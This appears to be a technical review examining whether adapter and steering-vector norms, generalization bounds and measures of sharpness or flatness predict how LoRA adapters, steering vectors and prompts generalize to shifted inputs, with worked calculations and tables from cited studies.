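Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LoRA*, use spectral norms to bound the generalization error G, defined as the expected loss on new data minus the training loss. With W₀ for the frozen weights, the bound is

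G(W₀ + ΔW) ≤ min( G(W₀) + Φ_ΔW , G(ΔW) + Φ_W₀ )

where the two Φ terms are corrections. The first option is the more useful for comparing adapters trained on the same data, because G(W₀) is then the same for all of them and only Φ_ΔW differs. If the network's activation functions turn zero into zero, this correction simplifies to

Φ_ΔW = 2KC [ Π(aᵢ + bᵢ) − Πaᵢ ]

Here aᵢ is the spectral norm of the frozen weights in layer i, bᵢ is that of the change, C is the maximum length of an input, and K depends on how steeply the loss and the activation functions can rise. The reasoning has three steps:

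1. On any input, the change can move the network's output by at most C times the bracket, multiplied by the steepness of the activation functions.
2. The loss on that input can therefore move by at most KC times the bracket.
3. The expected loss and the training loss can each move by that amount in opposite directions, which gives the factor of 2.

For a two-layer network with a = 2 and b = 0.1, the bracket is 2.1² − 2² = 0.41. Halving b reduces it to 0.20. With 32 layers and b = 0.1, the bracket is about 16 billion, so the correction may still rank adapters by size but cannot predict an actual loss.

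The bound assumes that inputs have a maximum length, that the loss and activation functions have limited slopes, and that training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution. It therefore covers held-out prompts from that distribution but not shifted ones. The first two steps hold for any single input, so they would also limit how much an adapter can change the frozen model's loss on a shifted prompt. This limits the harm an adapter can do but doesn't predict whether it will work, because if the frozen model fails on the prompt, an adapter that stays close to it will fail too.

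For the second option, Cadenhead and colleagues take an existing limit on G(ΔW), which for LoRA is

√( 2rqσ² ln 2 · Σ(mᵢ + nᵢ) / N )

where r is the rank, q the number of bits per learned number, mᵢ and nᵢ the dimensions of each adapted matrix, N the number of training examples and σ a measure of how widely the loss varies. Nothing in this formula depends on the learned values, so it is identical for every random seed. For a rank-8 adapter on one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, with 32-bit numbers, 400 examples and a loss between 0 and 1 (for which σ can be 0.5), it comes to about 43.

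Cadenhead and colleagues compared limits of this kind with the measured gap between test and training loss for several variants of LoRA. Some variants with equal limits had similar gaps, but other results didn't match the limits. For example, a variant that trains a chain of k adapters has a limit √k times that of a variant with a single adapter, yet the two behaved similarly. These comparisons were between training methods and used ordinary test data.

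### When a longer vector is better

For an averaged steering vector, the expected sign can reverse. Suppose someone rescales each training pair's activation difference δᵢ to length 1 before averaging, so that v = (1/N) Σ δᵢ. The squared length of v is

‖v‖² = v·v = (1/N) Σ δᵢ·v

Dividing both sides by ‖v‖ gives

‖v‖ = (1/N) Σ δᵢ·v / ‖v‖

Each δᵢ has length 1, so each term on the right is the cosine between δᵢ and the vector. The length of the vector therefore equals its directional agreement. For example, the differences (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have an agreement of 0.95, which is also the length of their mean, (0.9, 0.3).

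In that case, a longer vector means more consistent training data, and Braun and colleagues found that behaviours with higher agreement were easier to steer on held-out prompts. Choosing the shortest vector would therefore favour the least consistent data. Length also has the same main weakness as agreement, because both are high when all the training pairs share the same irrelevant feature.

Most researchers average the raw differences, which gives

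‖v‖ = (1/N) Σ ‖δᵢ‖ cos θᵢ

where θᵢ is the angle between δᵢ and v. This length mixes agreement with the size of the differences, a separate property of the training data that Braun examined alongside agreement. Tan and colleagues rescaled their vectors to a common length before measuring transfer, so length could not have explained which of their vectors transferred well.

### Lengths that depend on the training settings

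An optimized vector has no such link to agreement. Adam, a common optimizer, typically moves each entry by about the learning rate η at each step, so after T steps a vector with d entries can have moved at most roughly ηT√d. With η = 0.001, 200 steps and 4,096 entries, this limit is about 13. Doubling the learning rate or the number of steps doubles the limit, though in practice the vector moves less because steps in opposite directions cancel.

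Training also tends to increase the vector's norm, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A run that stops later will often have a larger norm for that reason alone. If the training code caps the norm at 10 and every run reaches the cap, the norm can't be used to distinguish between them. A fair comparison needs runs with the same stopping rule and cap, and ideally the same learning rate.

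Bao and colleagues train the strength α and the direction v as separate parameters and add αv to the activations. Only the product affects the model, so a strength of 10 with a vector of length 1 can be the same intervention as a strength of 1 with a vector of length 10. Comparing ‖v‖ with the length of an ordinary steering vector would therefore be meaningless. Bao and colleagues initialize the entries of v randomly with variance λ/n and set α to β√n, where n is the model's width and λ and β are settings. For a width of 4,096 with λ = 1 and β = 8, the initial length of v is about 1, but that of αv is about 512.

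The scale used in training may also affect which direction the optimizer finds. AxBench scores steering from 0 to 2 by whether responses express a given concept, follow the instruction and remain fluent. Vectors trained with the strength fixed at 1 scored 0.072 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.024 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.736 and 0.821 for vectors with jointly trained strengths. The fixed-strength vectors had their multipliers tuned after training, so a wrong final length probably does not explain the whole difference.

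Even the length of αv is not comparable across layers, because activations in the residual stream usually grow longer with depth. A vector of length 10 is half as long as an activation of length 20, but only 5% as long as one of length 200. Dividing the length of αv by the average activation length at the layer corrects for this. The number of steered tokens also matters. Bao and colleagues' prompt-only vectors often change the activations at just four prompt tokens, while conventional vectors also change those at every token of the response.

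Bao and colleagues' tests of conventional vectors provide some direct evidence about size under shifted prompts. They reduced the strength of finished vectors to 80% and 50%, then tried prompts rewritten to suppress the target concept. The full-strength vectors resisted suppression best. But stronger vectors also lowered accuracy on general knowledge and arithmetic questions, and reducing the strength did not remove the trade-off. With the direction unchanged, whether a larger vector was better depended on the kind of shifted prompt.

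### Different lengths, nearly the same behaviour

Two vectors can also differ greatly in length without differing much in effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves this for small interventions, where the model's response is approximately linear:

steered logits ≈ unsteered logits + λJv

The matrix J describes how each logit responds to a small change in the activation. If a vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ produce the same logits. Suppose v has length 3 and v₀ has length 4 and is perpendicular to v. Then v + v₀ has length 5 and v + 10v₀ has length about 40, but all three interventions have the same effect.

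The result depends on v₀ having no effect on any of the prompts. But J varies from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect on the training prompts could have an effect on shifted ones. Two vectors with identical training results could then behave differently after the shift, and the shorter one would be the safer choice because it omits the part that had no effect in training.

The researchers used averaged vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 and scored the responses with classifiers. The scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen; effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. Most differences remained small when the topics and genres changed. The largest differences, about 0.7, occurred on ordinary prompts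 for truthfulness and agreeableness, and the researchers attribute them to noisy classifiers.

Adding a vector of length 1 is a mild test, because that length may be tiny compared with the original vector. A stronger test added a perpendicular vector as long as v and measured the change in the logits directly. This vector changed the logits 54% to 84% as much as v did in Llama, and 85% to 105% as much in Qwen.

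The evidence is much better for similar classifier scores than for identical outputs. The paper cites as reassurance that replacing v with a random vector of equal length moved the logits even further, but replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of the same length is a change √2 times as large as adding one. If every direction had the same effect, the ratio of the smaller movement to the larger would be about 0.71, and in Qwen it was between 0.67 and 0.73. Similar scores are still enough to make length a doubtful signal, since a developer usually cares about formality or politeness, not every logit.

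The starting point can also add length that has no effect on the training prompts. Plain gradient descent never moves a vector v in directions that have no effect on any training prompt. If v starts at zero, it stays at zero in those directions, but if it starts at random, its initial component there remains after training. Distance from the starting point excludes that component, so it measures what the vector has learned better than length does.

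### Adapter size and shifted images

Albert, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report norms alongside results on shifted data in *Towards Higher Effective Rank in Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning using Khatri–Rao Product*. Their method, KRAdapter, builds a weight change from two small matrices, as LoRA does, but combines them so that the change can use every direction of the weight matrix. They used KRAdapter and four other compact methods to train three sizes of the image model CLIP on ImageNet photographs, then tested the models on shifted images such as sketches and artistic renditions.

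In the table, transfer is the gain in accuracy on shifted images divided by the gain on ordinary ones. The norm is the average Frobenius norm of the changes to the attention layers.

| Method | Small model: norm | Transfer | Medium model: norm | Transfer | Large model: norm | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KRAdapter | 2.3 | 0.45 | 2.8 | 0.49 | 5.5 | 0.48 |
| LoRA | 4.1 | 0.27 | 6.6 | 0.39 | 7.4 | 0.04 |
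| SinLoRA | 4.7 | 0.31 | 7.1 | 0.30 | 8.1 | 0.25 |
| Krona | 4.9 | 0.32 | 5.0 | 0.42 | 9.2 | 0.36 |
| RandLoRA | 5.7 | 0.28 | 11.8 | 0.29 | 21.2 | −0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.8 | 0.26 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 1.9 | 0.39 |

Among the five compact methods, the one with the smallest change transferred best in all three models. The rank correlations between a small norm and good transfer are 0.3, 1.0 and 0.6. Full fine-tuning made by far the smallest changes to these layers but transferred worst in two of the models, and including it lowers the first two correlations to −0.26 and 0.14. Choosing the method with the smallest norm out of all six would lose between 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on shifted images compared with choosing KRAdapter.

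Each row is a different training method, so the table does not show whether the smaller of two LoRA adapters would transfer better. Albert and colleagues also trained language models on multiple-choice questions and tested them on questions with two possible answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, KRAdapter averaged 64.7% and LoRA averaged 55.6%, but these results do not include norms.

KRAdapter's changes are also spread more evenly over many directions, which Albert and colleagues think is why they transfer well. Size and spread vary together in their data, so the comparison cannot show which of them explains the transfer.

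### Size or its distribution over directions

*Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to separating them. The experiment used 18 finished rank-16 adapters for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on coding, mathematics or instruction following. Its method, LoRA-Norm, keeps each adapter's directions but changes its singular values. A fixed formula raises the small values relative to the large ones, and a rescaling step restores their original sum. The method needs no data or further training.

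Restoring the sum preserves the nuclear norm, but the Frobenius norm still falls, as in the first two rows of the table of singular values. LoRA-Norm therefore makes an adapter both more even and smaller. To tell these effects apart, Tian and colleagues measured how strongly each adapter acts on real inputs. The average squared change in a layer's output is

c² Σ sᵢ²qᵢ

where c is the adapter's scaling constant, α/r, and qᵢ is the average squared size of the input along direction i. A direction with a large singular value contributes little if inputs rarely point that way. Tian and colleagues estimated qᵢ from training examples, so this quantity, which they call functional energy, qualifies as a training-time signal.

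They then shrank each original adapter to the same functional energy as its LoRA-Norm version. They used a single scaling factor per weight matrix, so the relative sizes of the singular values within each matrix did not change.

| Version | Functional energy | Score on own task (%) | Score on other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0 | 66.47 | 69.99 |
| Original adapter | 100% | 68.00 | 69.55 |
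| LoRA-Norm | 9.7% | 72.08 | 72.79 |
| Original shrunk to the same energy | 9.7% | 72.70 | 72.47 |

Plain shrinking did about as well as LoRA-Norm, and the 95% intervals for the difference include zero on both measures, so most of the improvement comes from the change in size. Removing the adapter altogether gives lower scores on both measures, so the best size is somewhere between zero and the original. Shrinking helped here only because the original adapters were too strong.

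The choice of norm also matters. When Tian and colleagues instead shrank the adapters to the same Frobenius norm as LoRA-Norm, the adapters did 1.44 points worse than LoRA-Norm on their own tasks and 1.23 points worse on the others. In a typical matrix, they still had 2.88 times LoRA-Norm's functional energy, because the Frobenius norm is calculated from the weights alone and doesn't measure how strongly an adapter acts on real inputs.

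Spreading the energy more evenly brought no consistent benefit. LoRA-Norm raised an index of how many directions share the energy, which has a maximum of 16, from 2.0 to 7.4. Pushing the index close to 16 lowered average scores on the adapters' own tasks and on the other tasks. Adding the index to a regression that already included functional energy did not reliably improve predictions of how edited versions of the same adapter would rank.

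These experiments change the strength of one adapter at a time, which is a different problem from choosing between separately trained adapters. That choice can matter even when the adapters perform almost equally on the task they were trained for. In the study, the scores of three Qwen adapters trained on mathematics had a standard deviation of 0.09 points on that task but 4.10 points on other tasks. No published study seems to have ranked separately trained vectors, prefixes or adapters for one behaviour by norm and then checked the ranking on shifted prompts.

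## Sharpness: how well the intervention survives small changes to itself

Tian and colleagues shrank a finished adapter, which changes its learned numbers in one particular way. Sharpness measures how much the training loss rises when those numbers change slightly in any direction. A solution is sharp if a small change raises the loss a lot, and flat if the loss hardly moves. The usual argument for flat solutions is that new data change the shape of the loss a little, so a flat solution keeps a low loss, while a sharp one may not.

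This argument applies almost literally to a steering vector v. If a shifted prompt changes the activation at the steered token from h to h + e, the steered activation becomes h + e + v, which is the same as adding v + e to the original activation. A vector that still works after small changes to itself should also work after the same changes to the activation. But a new prompt also changes the activations at other tokens and may need a different answer, and e may be far larger than the changes used to measure sharpness.

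Many studies report better results from training models to be flat. Using sharpness as a training-time signal instead means measuring it in several finished runs and using it to pick the best one. The evidence that this works is much weaker than the evidence for training models to be flat, which is fairly good.

### Definitions and measurement

Let θ be the learned numbers, L(θ) the training loss and δ a change to θ. The definitions here follow Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a radius ρ:

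S_max = max L(θ + δ) − L(θ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

Average sharpness is the expected rise under random changes, where each entry of δ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ρ:

S_avg = E[L(θ + δ)] − L(θ)

Scale-adjusted sharpness changes each number in proportion to its size. It replaces δᵢ with |θᵢ|uᵢ, then takes the maximum over ‖u‖ ≤ ρ or the average over random u.

The first two formulas use ρ differently. A random change to 4,096 numbers has a length of about ρ√4,096, or 64ρ, while the worst-case change has a length of at most ρ.

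Worst-case and average sharpness can also rank vectors differently. At a minimum of the loss and for small ρ, worst-case sharpness is approximately ½ρ² times the largest curvature, and average sharpness is approximately ½ρ² times the sum of the curvatures. Suppose vector P has curvatures of 8 and 0 in two directions, and vector Q has 5 and 5. With ρ = 0.1, Q looks flatter on worst-case sharpness (0.025, compared with 0.04 for P), but P looks flatter on average sharpness (0.04, compared with 0.05 for Q).

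| Kind | Steering vector | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Add a random vector to v, recompute the training loss, repeat about 20 times and average the rise | Do the same with random numbers added to B and A |
| Worst-case | Move v uphill along the gradient of the loss, pulling it back whenever it leaves the radius, and record the highest loss | Do the same with B and A together |
| Scale-adjusted | Multiply each entry of the change by the size of the matching entry of v | Multiply each entry of the change by the size of the matching entry of B or A |

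Andriushchenko and colleagues found that about 20 uphill steps are usually enough. They also split the training data into small groups, find the worst change for each group and average the results, because this version tracked generalization better in earlier work. For 400 training prompts, 20 steps take 8,000 forward and backward passes, far fewer than most training runs need.

Comparisons of sharpness between interventions can mislead when training stopped early. Away from a minimum, the loss has a slope, and worst-case sharpness is roughly ρ times the length of the gradient, so it mostly measures how unfinished the training was. Averaged steering vectors nearly always have this problem, because averaging does not minimise the loss on the model's output. Measuring their sharpness on the objective they do minimise, the expected squared distance, does not help. Adding δ to the mean difference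 raises that objective by exactly ‖δ‖², whatever the data, so every averaged vector has the same sharpness.

Sharpness also depends on the margin. For a two-option question, the curvature of the usual loss with respect to the margin is 0.105 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, so longer training or a larger multiplier can make a vector look flatter without improving its direction. Andriushchenko and colleagues also measure sharpness after dividing the logits by their standard deviation, which removes this effect. But with only two options, the normalized logits always differ by exactly 2, so the measured sharpness doesn't change until an answer flips. Computing it over the whole vocabulary, or comparing runs with equal training loss, avoids this problem.

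Activations usually grow longer with depth, so comparisons between vectors from different layers are fairer when the radius ρ is a fixed fraction of each layer's average activation length.

### One adapter with many values of sharpness

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised the best-known objection to using sharpness to predict generalization. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's weights by the same constant changes the sharpness but none of the outputs, so the network generalizes exactly as before.

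Their main proofs concern networks with rectifier units, which turn negative numbers into zero. The objection applies even more simply to LoRA, because

(cB)(A/c) = BA

for any c other than zero. By the same calculation as in Dinh and colleagues, the curvature in the directions of B is divided by c², and the curvature in the directions of A is multiplied by c². In the smallest possible example, B and A are single numbers and the loss is ½(BA − 1)².

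| B | A | BA | Largest curvature | Largest scale-adjusted curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100.01 | 2 |

Both rows describe the same adapter, yet one looks 50 times as sharp as the other. Worst-case sharpness at a fixed radius has the same weakness. If we choose c so that cB has length ρ, a change of length ρ can set cB to zero, which removes the adapter. If the training loss is 0.1 with the adapter and 2.0 without it, the worst-case sharpness is at least 1.9, however flat the adapter looked before the rescaling.

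Training settings can affect an adapter's raw sharpness in a similar way to rescaling its matrices. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, ‖B‖² − ‖A‖² keeps its initial value, so runs that differ only in their random seed tend to have a similar balance between B and A. The balance may differ between runs that use different initial scales or separate learning rates for the two matrices, and if it does, their raw sharpness is hard to compare.

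A plain steering vector has no such symmetry. The model adds v to the activation, and no other learned number can compensate for multiplying v by c. A vector with a separately trained strength, as in Bao and colleagues, does have the symmetry, because only the product of strength and direction affects the model. Measuring sharpness on the product removes it.

Scale-adjusted sharpness solves the rescaling problem for LoRA. Multiplying B by c also multiplies the permitted changes to B by c, which cancels the effect of rescaling on sharpness, as the last column of the table shows. But in an adapter of rank 2 or more, mixing the channels can also leave the product BA unchanged. For example, B = (1, 0) with the column A = (1, 0) gives the same product, 1, as B = (0.71, 0.71) with A = (0.71, 0.71). With the same loss as before, the scale-adjusted curvatures sum to 2 for the first pair and 1 for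 the second. The invariance proof in Andriushchenko and colleagues covers rescaling individual numbers but not mixing channels.

A more complete remedy is to perturb the weight change BA directly. The measured sharpness then depends only on the adapter's effect on the weights, but it also reflects perturbations that no adapter of that rank could produce.

For a plain steering vector, adjusting sharpness for scale is unnecessary and can be misleading. If two vectors have the same curvatures but every entry of one is twice as large, its scale-adjusted sharpness at a small radius is four times as high, so the measure partly duplicates the norm.

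### Sharper models that did better on shifted data

Much of the early support for sharpness as a predictor of generalization came from small image classifiers, such as those studied by Jiang and colleagues. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested scale-adjusted sharpness on larger, more modern models. None of their experiments supported the hypothesis that sharpness correlates strongly with generalization, or even the weaker one that the flattest models generalize well.

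| Models | What varied | Ordinary test data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout, learning rate | No useful relation, or sharper models did better | No useful relation, or sharper models did better |
| 72 CLIP models: 71 fine-tuned on ImageNet and the original | Learning rate, training length, augmentation and others | No useful relation | Sharper models did better |
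| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on sentence pairs | Random seed only | Correlation of at most 0.04 | Correlation of at most 0.04 |

The sharper CLIP models plausibly had lower error on all three shifted sets because they kept more of the original model's features. CLIP learned those features from a far larger dataset than ImageNet, and they work well on unusual images. The shifted sets included sketches, artistic renditions and photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. A high learning rate tends to lead to a flat solution, but it also changes the features more, so the models that kept more of them were the sharper ones trained at a low learning rate.

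This could easily happen with learned interventions too. If ten adapters differ in learning rate, the flattest may be the one that changed the frozen model most. Sharpness would then partly reflect the learning rate. Whether a high learning rate helps depends on the task, though it often does for networks trained from scratch.

The BERT experiment is the closest to choosing between finished runs. It used 50 of the 100 models that McCoy and colleagues had trained with the same data and settings. On one set of shifted sentences, the error ranged from about 45% to 95%, but sharpness predicted almost none of this variation. With 50 runs, a Kendall correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so a weak relation is possible but a strong one is unlikely. However, these were full fine-tuning runs, not learned interventions.

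Andriushchenko and colleagues then returned to CIFAR-10 to check whether transformers, large datasets or unfinished training explained the failures. They trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers, kept those with at most 1% training error, and tried twelve definitions of sharpness. Among residual networks trained with the same data augmentation, flatter ones had lower test error. Across all the residual networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with normalized logits and −0.36 without. For the transformers, it was −0.68 without normalization, so sharper ones tended to have lower test error. The pattern was even less clear on corrupted images.

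A simple model helps explain why no single definition of sharpness works everywhere. In a type of linear network, Andriushchenko and colleagues show that a suitably scaled average sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, while worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute coefficient. A solution with coefficients (3, 0, 0) therefore has lower average sharpness than one with (1.5, 1.5, 1.5), at 3 against 4.5, but higher worst-case sharpness, at 3 against 1.5. The average is the better guide when only a few inputs matter and the worst case is better when all of them do, so the choice of measure depends on knowing how many inputs matter.

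Some later results are more favourable. Nakai and colleagues got fairly low regret on corrupted images when they chose classifiers by sharpness, and Cheng and colleagues found that sharpness became far more informative at a larger radius. In *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on handwritten digits at several angles of rotation and tested them on an angle not used in training. They used four training methods with six seeds each, and flatter networks tended to be more accurate at the new angle. But the trend may partly reflect differences between methods, because one method is designed to find flat solutions and the researchers had to align the methods' sharpness scales to plot them together.

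All three studies used small image networks trained from scratch. Among the models Andriushchenko and colleagues tested, those that started from an existing model, as learned interventions do, gave the weakest evidence that flatness predicts generalization.

### A bound on error under shift

Zou and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why flatness might help under a shift. They divide all possible examples into K cells and ask how much the loss can vary within a cell. If a shifted example falls in the same cell as a training example, its loss should be similar. With probability at least 1 − p, the bound is

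shifted loss ≤ training loss + M·D + 2ε + 3M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/p)) / n)

Here M is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and ε is the most that the loss can vary within a cell. D measures the shift by summing, over all cells, the absolute difference between the cell's share of the training examples and its share of the shifted examples. D is zero if the shift only moves examples within their cells.

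Sharpness enters through ε. Zou and colleagues define it as

κ = ‖w‖² × (sum of the curvatures of the training loss)

where w is the vector of trained weights, and they prove that ε is at most a quantity that rises with κ. A flatter solution therefore has a lower limit on ε, and so a lower limit on the shifted loss. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer with random, fixed weights, and training changes only the output weights.
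- Within each cell, the curvature of the loss changes smoothly from one example to the next.
- In each cell, the training example with the highest loss lies close to a point where the loss is lowest.

The link between ε and κ also holds only with a certain probability over the random hidden weights. The researchers extend it to ridge regression and to a simple two-layer linear network, and note that there is no theorem yet for general networks. None of these cases covers a steering vector in the middle of a transformer.

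The bound is also weakest where a forecast would be most useful, on prompts unlike those in training. If a new subject or system message puts every shifted prompt in cells with no training prompts, D is 2. The bound then adds 2M to a loss that cannot exceed M, so it rules out no result, however flat the intervention is. The last term is also large, at 0.69 for ten cells and 1.81 for a hundred, with 400 training prompts, M = 1 and p = 0.05. Using fewer cells lowers this term, but each cell then covers more varied prompts, which raises ε.

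Ranking adapters by the bound can put them in the wrong order, even when they were trained on the same data. D and the last term are then the same for every adapter, so only training loss and ε differ. But κ only sets an upper limit on ε, so the adapter with the lower κ can still have the higher error.

In their ridge regression test, Zou and colleagues trained on 50 points and then gradually rotated the true coefficients away from those that generated the training data. Stronger regularization gave lower sharpness and a smaller rise in error. But regularization also shrinks the coefficients, so the flatter models may have done better because they had learned less. When the true coefficients are fully reversed, a model that always predicts zero has only a quarter of the squared error of one that fitted the original data perfectly.

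### Flat solutions that fail

Flatness by itself does not guarantee good results, even in simple problems. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) constructs convex counterexamples. A convex loss has no separate valleys, though it can have many equally good minima.

In their construction, each training example is a row of switches, each on or off at random, and the model has one weight per switch plus one extra weight. An example penalizes a weight only if its switch is on. With ten examples and 1,024 switches, each switch has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being off in all ten, so the chance that at least one switch is off throughout is about 63%. The training data cannot reveal anything about the weight for that switch. The loss on an example is

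½ max(r − ρ, 0)²

where r is the length of the vector of weights that the example penalizes, always including the extra weight. Now compare two solutions:

1. The unseen switch has a weight of 1 and all other weights are zero. No training example penalizes it, and any change of length up to ρ leaves the training loss at zero, so this solution is perfectly flat. But the switch is on in half of all new examples, and with ρ = 0.5 each of these has a loss of 0.125.
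2. The extra weight equals ρ and all others are zero. The loss is zero on every example, old or new. But raising the extra weight at all raises the training loss, so this solution is sharp.

Choosing by flatness would select the solution that fails on new data. The same problem also has flat solutions that generalize well, so flatness is not harmful in itself here, but it cannot reveal an error that the training data contain no information about. Similarly, a component of a steering vector that has no effect on any training prompt is perfectly flat, regardless of its effect under a new system message.

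The construction is a worst case, and for 400 training examples it would need more than 10¹²⁰ weights, while a steering vector in the example model has 4,096. It also covers only new examples of the same kind as the training data. It refutes a general guarantee but doesn't show how often flatness is misleading in practice.

Schliserman and colleagues also studied sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), the most common way to train for flatness. Each step of SAM moves the learned numbers a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original numbers. In one of their constructions, SAM reaches a sharp minimum even though a flat one exists. In another, it finds a solution that fits the training data but generalizes badly, while ordinary gradient descent is known to do well on problems of this kind. So an improvement from SAM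 in practice does not prove that the final solution is flat, or that flatness caused the improvement.

### Training prefixes and adapters to be flat

Most of the evidence on small interventions concerns training. *Flatness-Aware Prompt Selection Improves Accuracy and Sample Efficiency* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) compares SAM with the ordinary optimizer Adam, at the same learning rate, for training ten-token prefixes for GPT-2 medium on three text classification tasks. SAM did better on all three. On AGNews, a task of sorting news stories by topic, accuracy was 86.4% with Adam (standard deviation 0.2) and 87.3% with SAM (standard deviation 0.1). The test data were of the same kind as the training data.

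Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *EFlat-LoRA*, adapt SAM to LoRA. Applying SAM to B and A separately causes a problem related to the rescaling objection. If the changes are E_B and E_A, the adapter becomes

(B + E_B)(A + E_A) = BA + E_B A + B E_A + E_B E_A

In LoRA, the effect of changing matrix B depends on the size of matrix A, and vice versa, so the worst pair of changes may not match the worst change to the full matrix. Flat-LoRA estimates the worst change to the full matrix and converts it into a change to B alone. The conversion is approximate because changing B can only affect the few input directions that A reads. A faster version, EFlat-LoRA, keeps a running average of past changes and takes 1.1 to 1.2 times as long as ordinary LoRA, compared with 2.1 times for Flat-LoRA.

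Trained on few examples, RoBERTa-large averaged 80.0% over six language tasks with ordinary LoRA, 81.3% with LoRA and plain SAM, 82.3% with EFlat-LoRA and 83.1% with Flat-LoRA. On the larger GLUE benchmark, EFlat-LoRA averaged 89.4, compared with 88.4 for ordinary LoRA. The figures for ordinary LoRA and plain SAM come from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up could explain part of these gains.

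The benefit also depends on the radius. The table gives results for Qwen-VL-Chat, a model that handles images and text.

| Training | ScienceQA (%) | VizWiz (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 90.1 | 50.69 |
| EFlat-LoRA, ρ = 0.05 | 90.0 | 51.7 |
| EFlat-LoRA, ρ = 0.1 | 90.0 | 50.6 |
| EFlat-LoRA, ρ = 0.2 | 91.6 | 51.0 |
| EFlat-LoRA, ρ = 0.6 | 89.6 | 50.0 |

Only three of the eight EFlat-LoRA results beat ordinary LoRA. The reported gains of 1.5 and 1.0 points come from comparing the best of four EFlat-LoRA radii on each dataset with a single ordinary LoRA result.

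Deng and colleagues conclude that the generalization of LoRA is closely related to sharpness. But they compare the accuracies of training methods, which cannot establish that measured sharpness ranks finished adapters by how well they generalize. SAM changes the whole course of training, so its adapters may also differ from ordinary ones in norm, margin or training loss. Even if lower sharpness explains the average difference between the methods, it may not explain the differences between five adapters that all come from ordinary training.

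### Sharpness of text prompts

In two studies, researchers chose between finished prompts made of ordinary text, not trained vectors. Shen and colleagues wrote 20 instructions for each of six classification tasks and ran them on four sizes of GPT-2. To measure a prompt's flatness, they kept the prompt fixed, added small random changes to the model's weights, and measured how much the predictions changed. Doing the same for a learned intervention would mean perturbing the frozen model and leaving the intervention unchanged, which would not measure sharpness as defined above.

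Flatness alone predicted a prompt's accuracy poorly, but it helped when the researchers combined it with an existing score, such as the mutual information between the inputs and the model's predictions. Compared with earlier scores, the combination raised the correlation with accuracy by an average of 10% and the accuracy of the chosen prompt by 5%. This fits their theory, which calls for minimising the loss plus a multiple of the flatness term. Flatness is not enough by itself because a prompt that makes the model confidently give the same wrong answer would be very flat. The weight on flatness needs tuning, for which they used eight labelled examples per class.

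This is direct evidence that a measure of flatness can help rank finished candidates, but only as a supplement to a measure of fit. If several adapters have the same training loss, the measure of fit can't distinguish them, which leaves only flatness to rank them. The study also tested on the same kind of prompts as in training, so it doesn't show whether the result holds for shifted prompts.

Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Magic Words*, define sharpness over rewordings. For a prompt p, their quantity is the highest loss among prompts with nearly the same meaning:

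L_S(p) = max L(p′), over all rewordings p′ close to p

The prompt-optimization method TARE uses one language model to reword the current prompt and finds the rewording that does worst. Another model then proposes improved prompts, and TARE keeps the candidate whose worst rewording does best. The tests covered four reasoning tasks and five models. With Llama 3.1 8B on a task about tracking shuffled objects, TARE reached 90.0% and a refined version 93.5%, compared with 86.3% for TextGrad, which optimizes a prompt without considering its rewordings. With Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics, all three scored 81.8%. As with SAM, these results measure the effect of searching for robust prompts, not how well the sharpness of finished prompts predicts their accuracy.

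One could also test a trained prefix or steering vector by holding it fixed and rewording the training prompts. The rise in loss would still be a training-time signal, provided that the rewordings come from the training data and not from the shifted prompts. This test would probably have caught the steering vector in *Beyond Owls* that failed when its input numbers were written as English words, a weakness that small changes to the vector itself might not reveal. However, the test covers only the kinds of change that someone thinks to include.

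### Changed instructions for robots

*Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhang and Bisk, 2026) reports measured sharpness alongside success under changed instructions. The models control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. After training on a small set of tasks, such models often ignore the instruction. If every training example in a scene says to pick up the cream cheese, the robot may pick it up even when told to pick up the butter.

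The researchers trained one model, π₀.₅, in six ways on 40 simulated tasks, then tested it on three benchmarks that put new instructions in familiar scenes. Each task had 50 attempts. Sharpness here is the worst-case rise in loss divided by one plus the loss, times 100. Weight averaging means averaging the weights from several points in training.

| Training method | Sharpness | LIBERO-PRO (%) | LangGap (%) | LIBERO-CF (%) |
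|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 0.010 | 42.2 | 35.5 | 51.4 |
| SAM and weight averaging | 0.012 | 43.6 | 38.2 | 53.3 |
| Weight averaging | 0.015 | 34.6 | 35.1 | 46.4 |
| Weight decay | 0.021 | 37.7 | 34.4 | 48.7 |
| Low learning rate only | 0.022 | 35.6 | 33.2 | 48.5 |
| LoRA | 0.032 | 29.7 | 32.5 | 39.9 |

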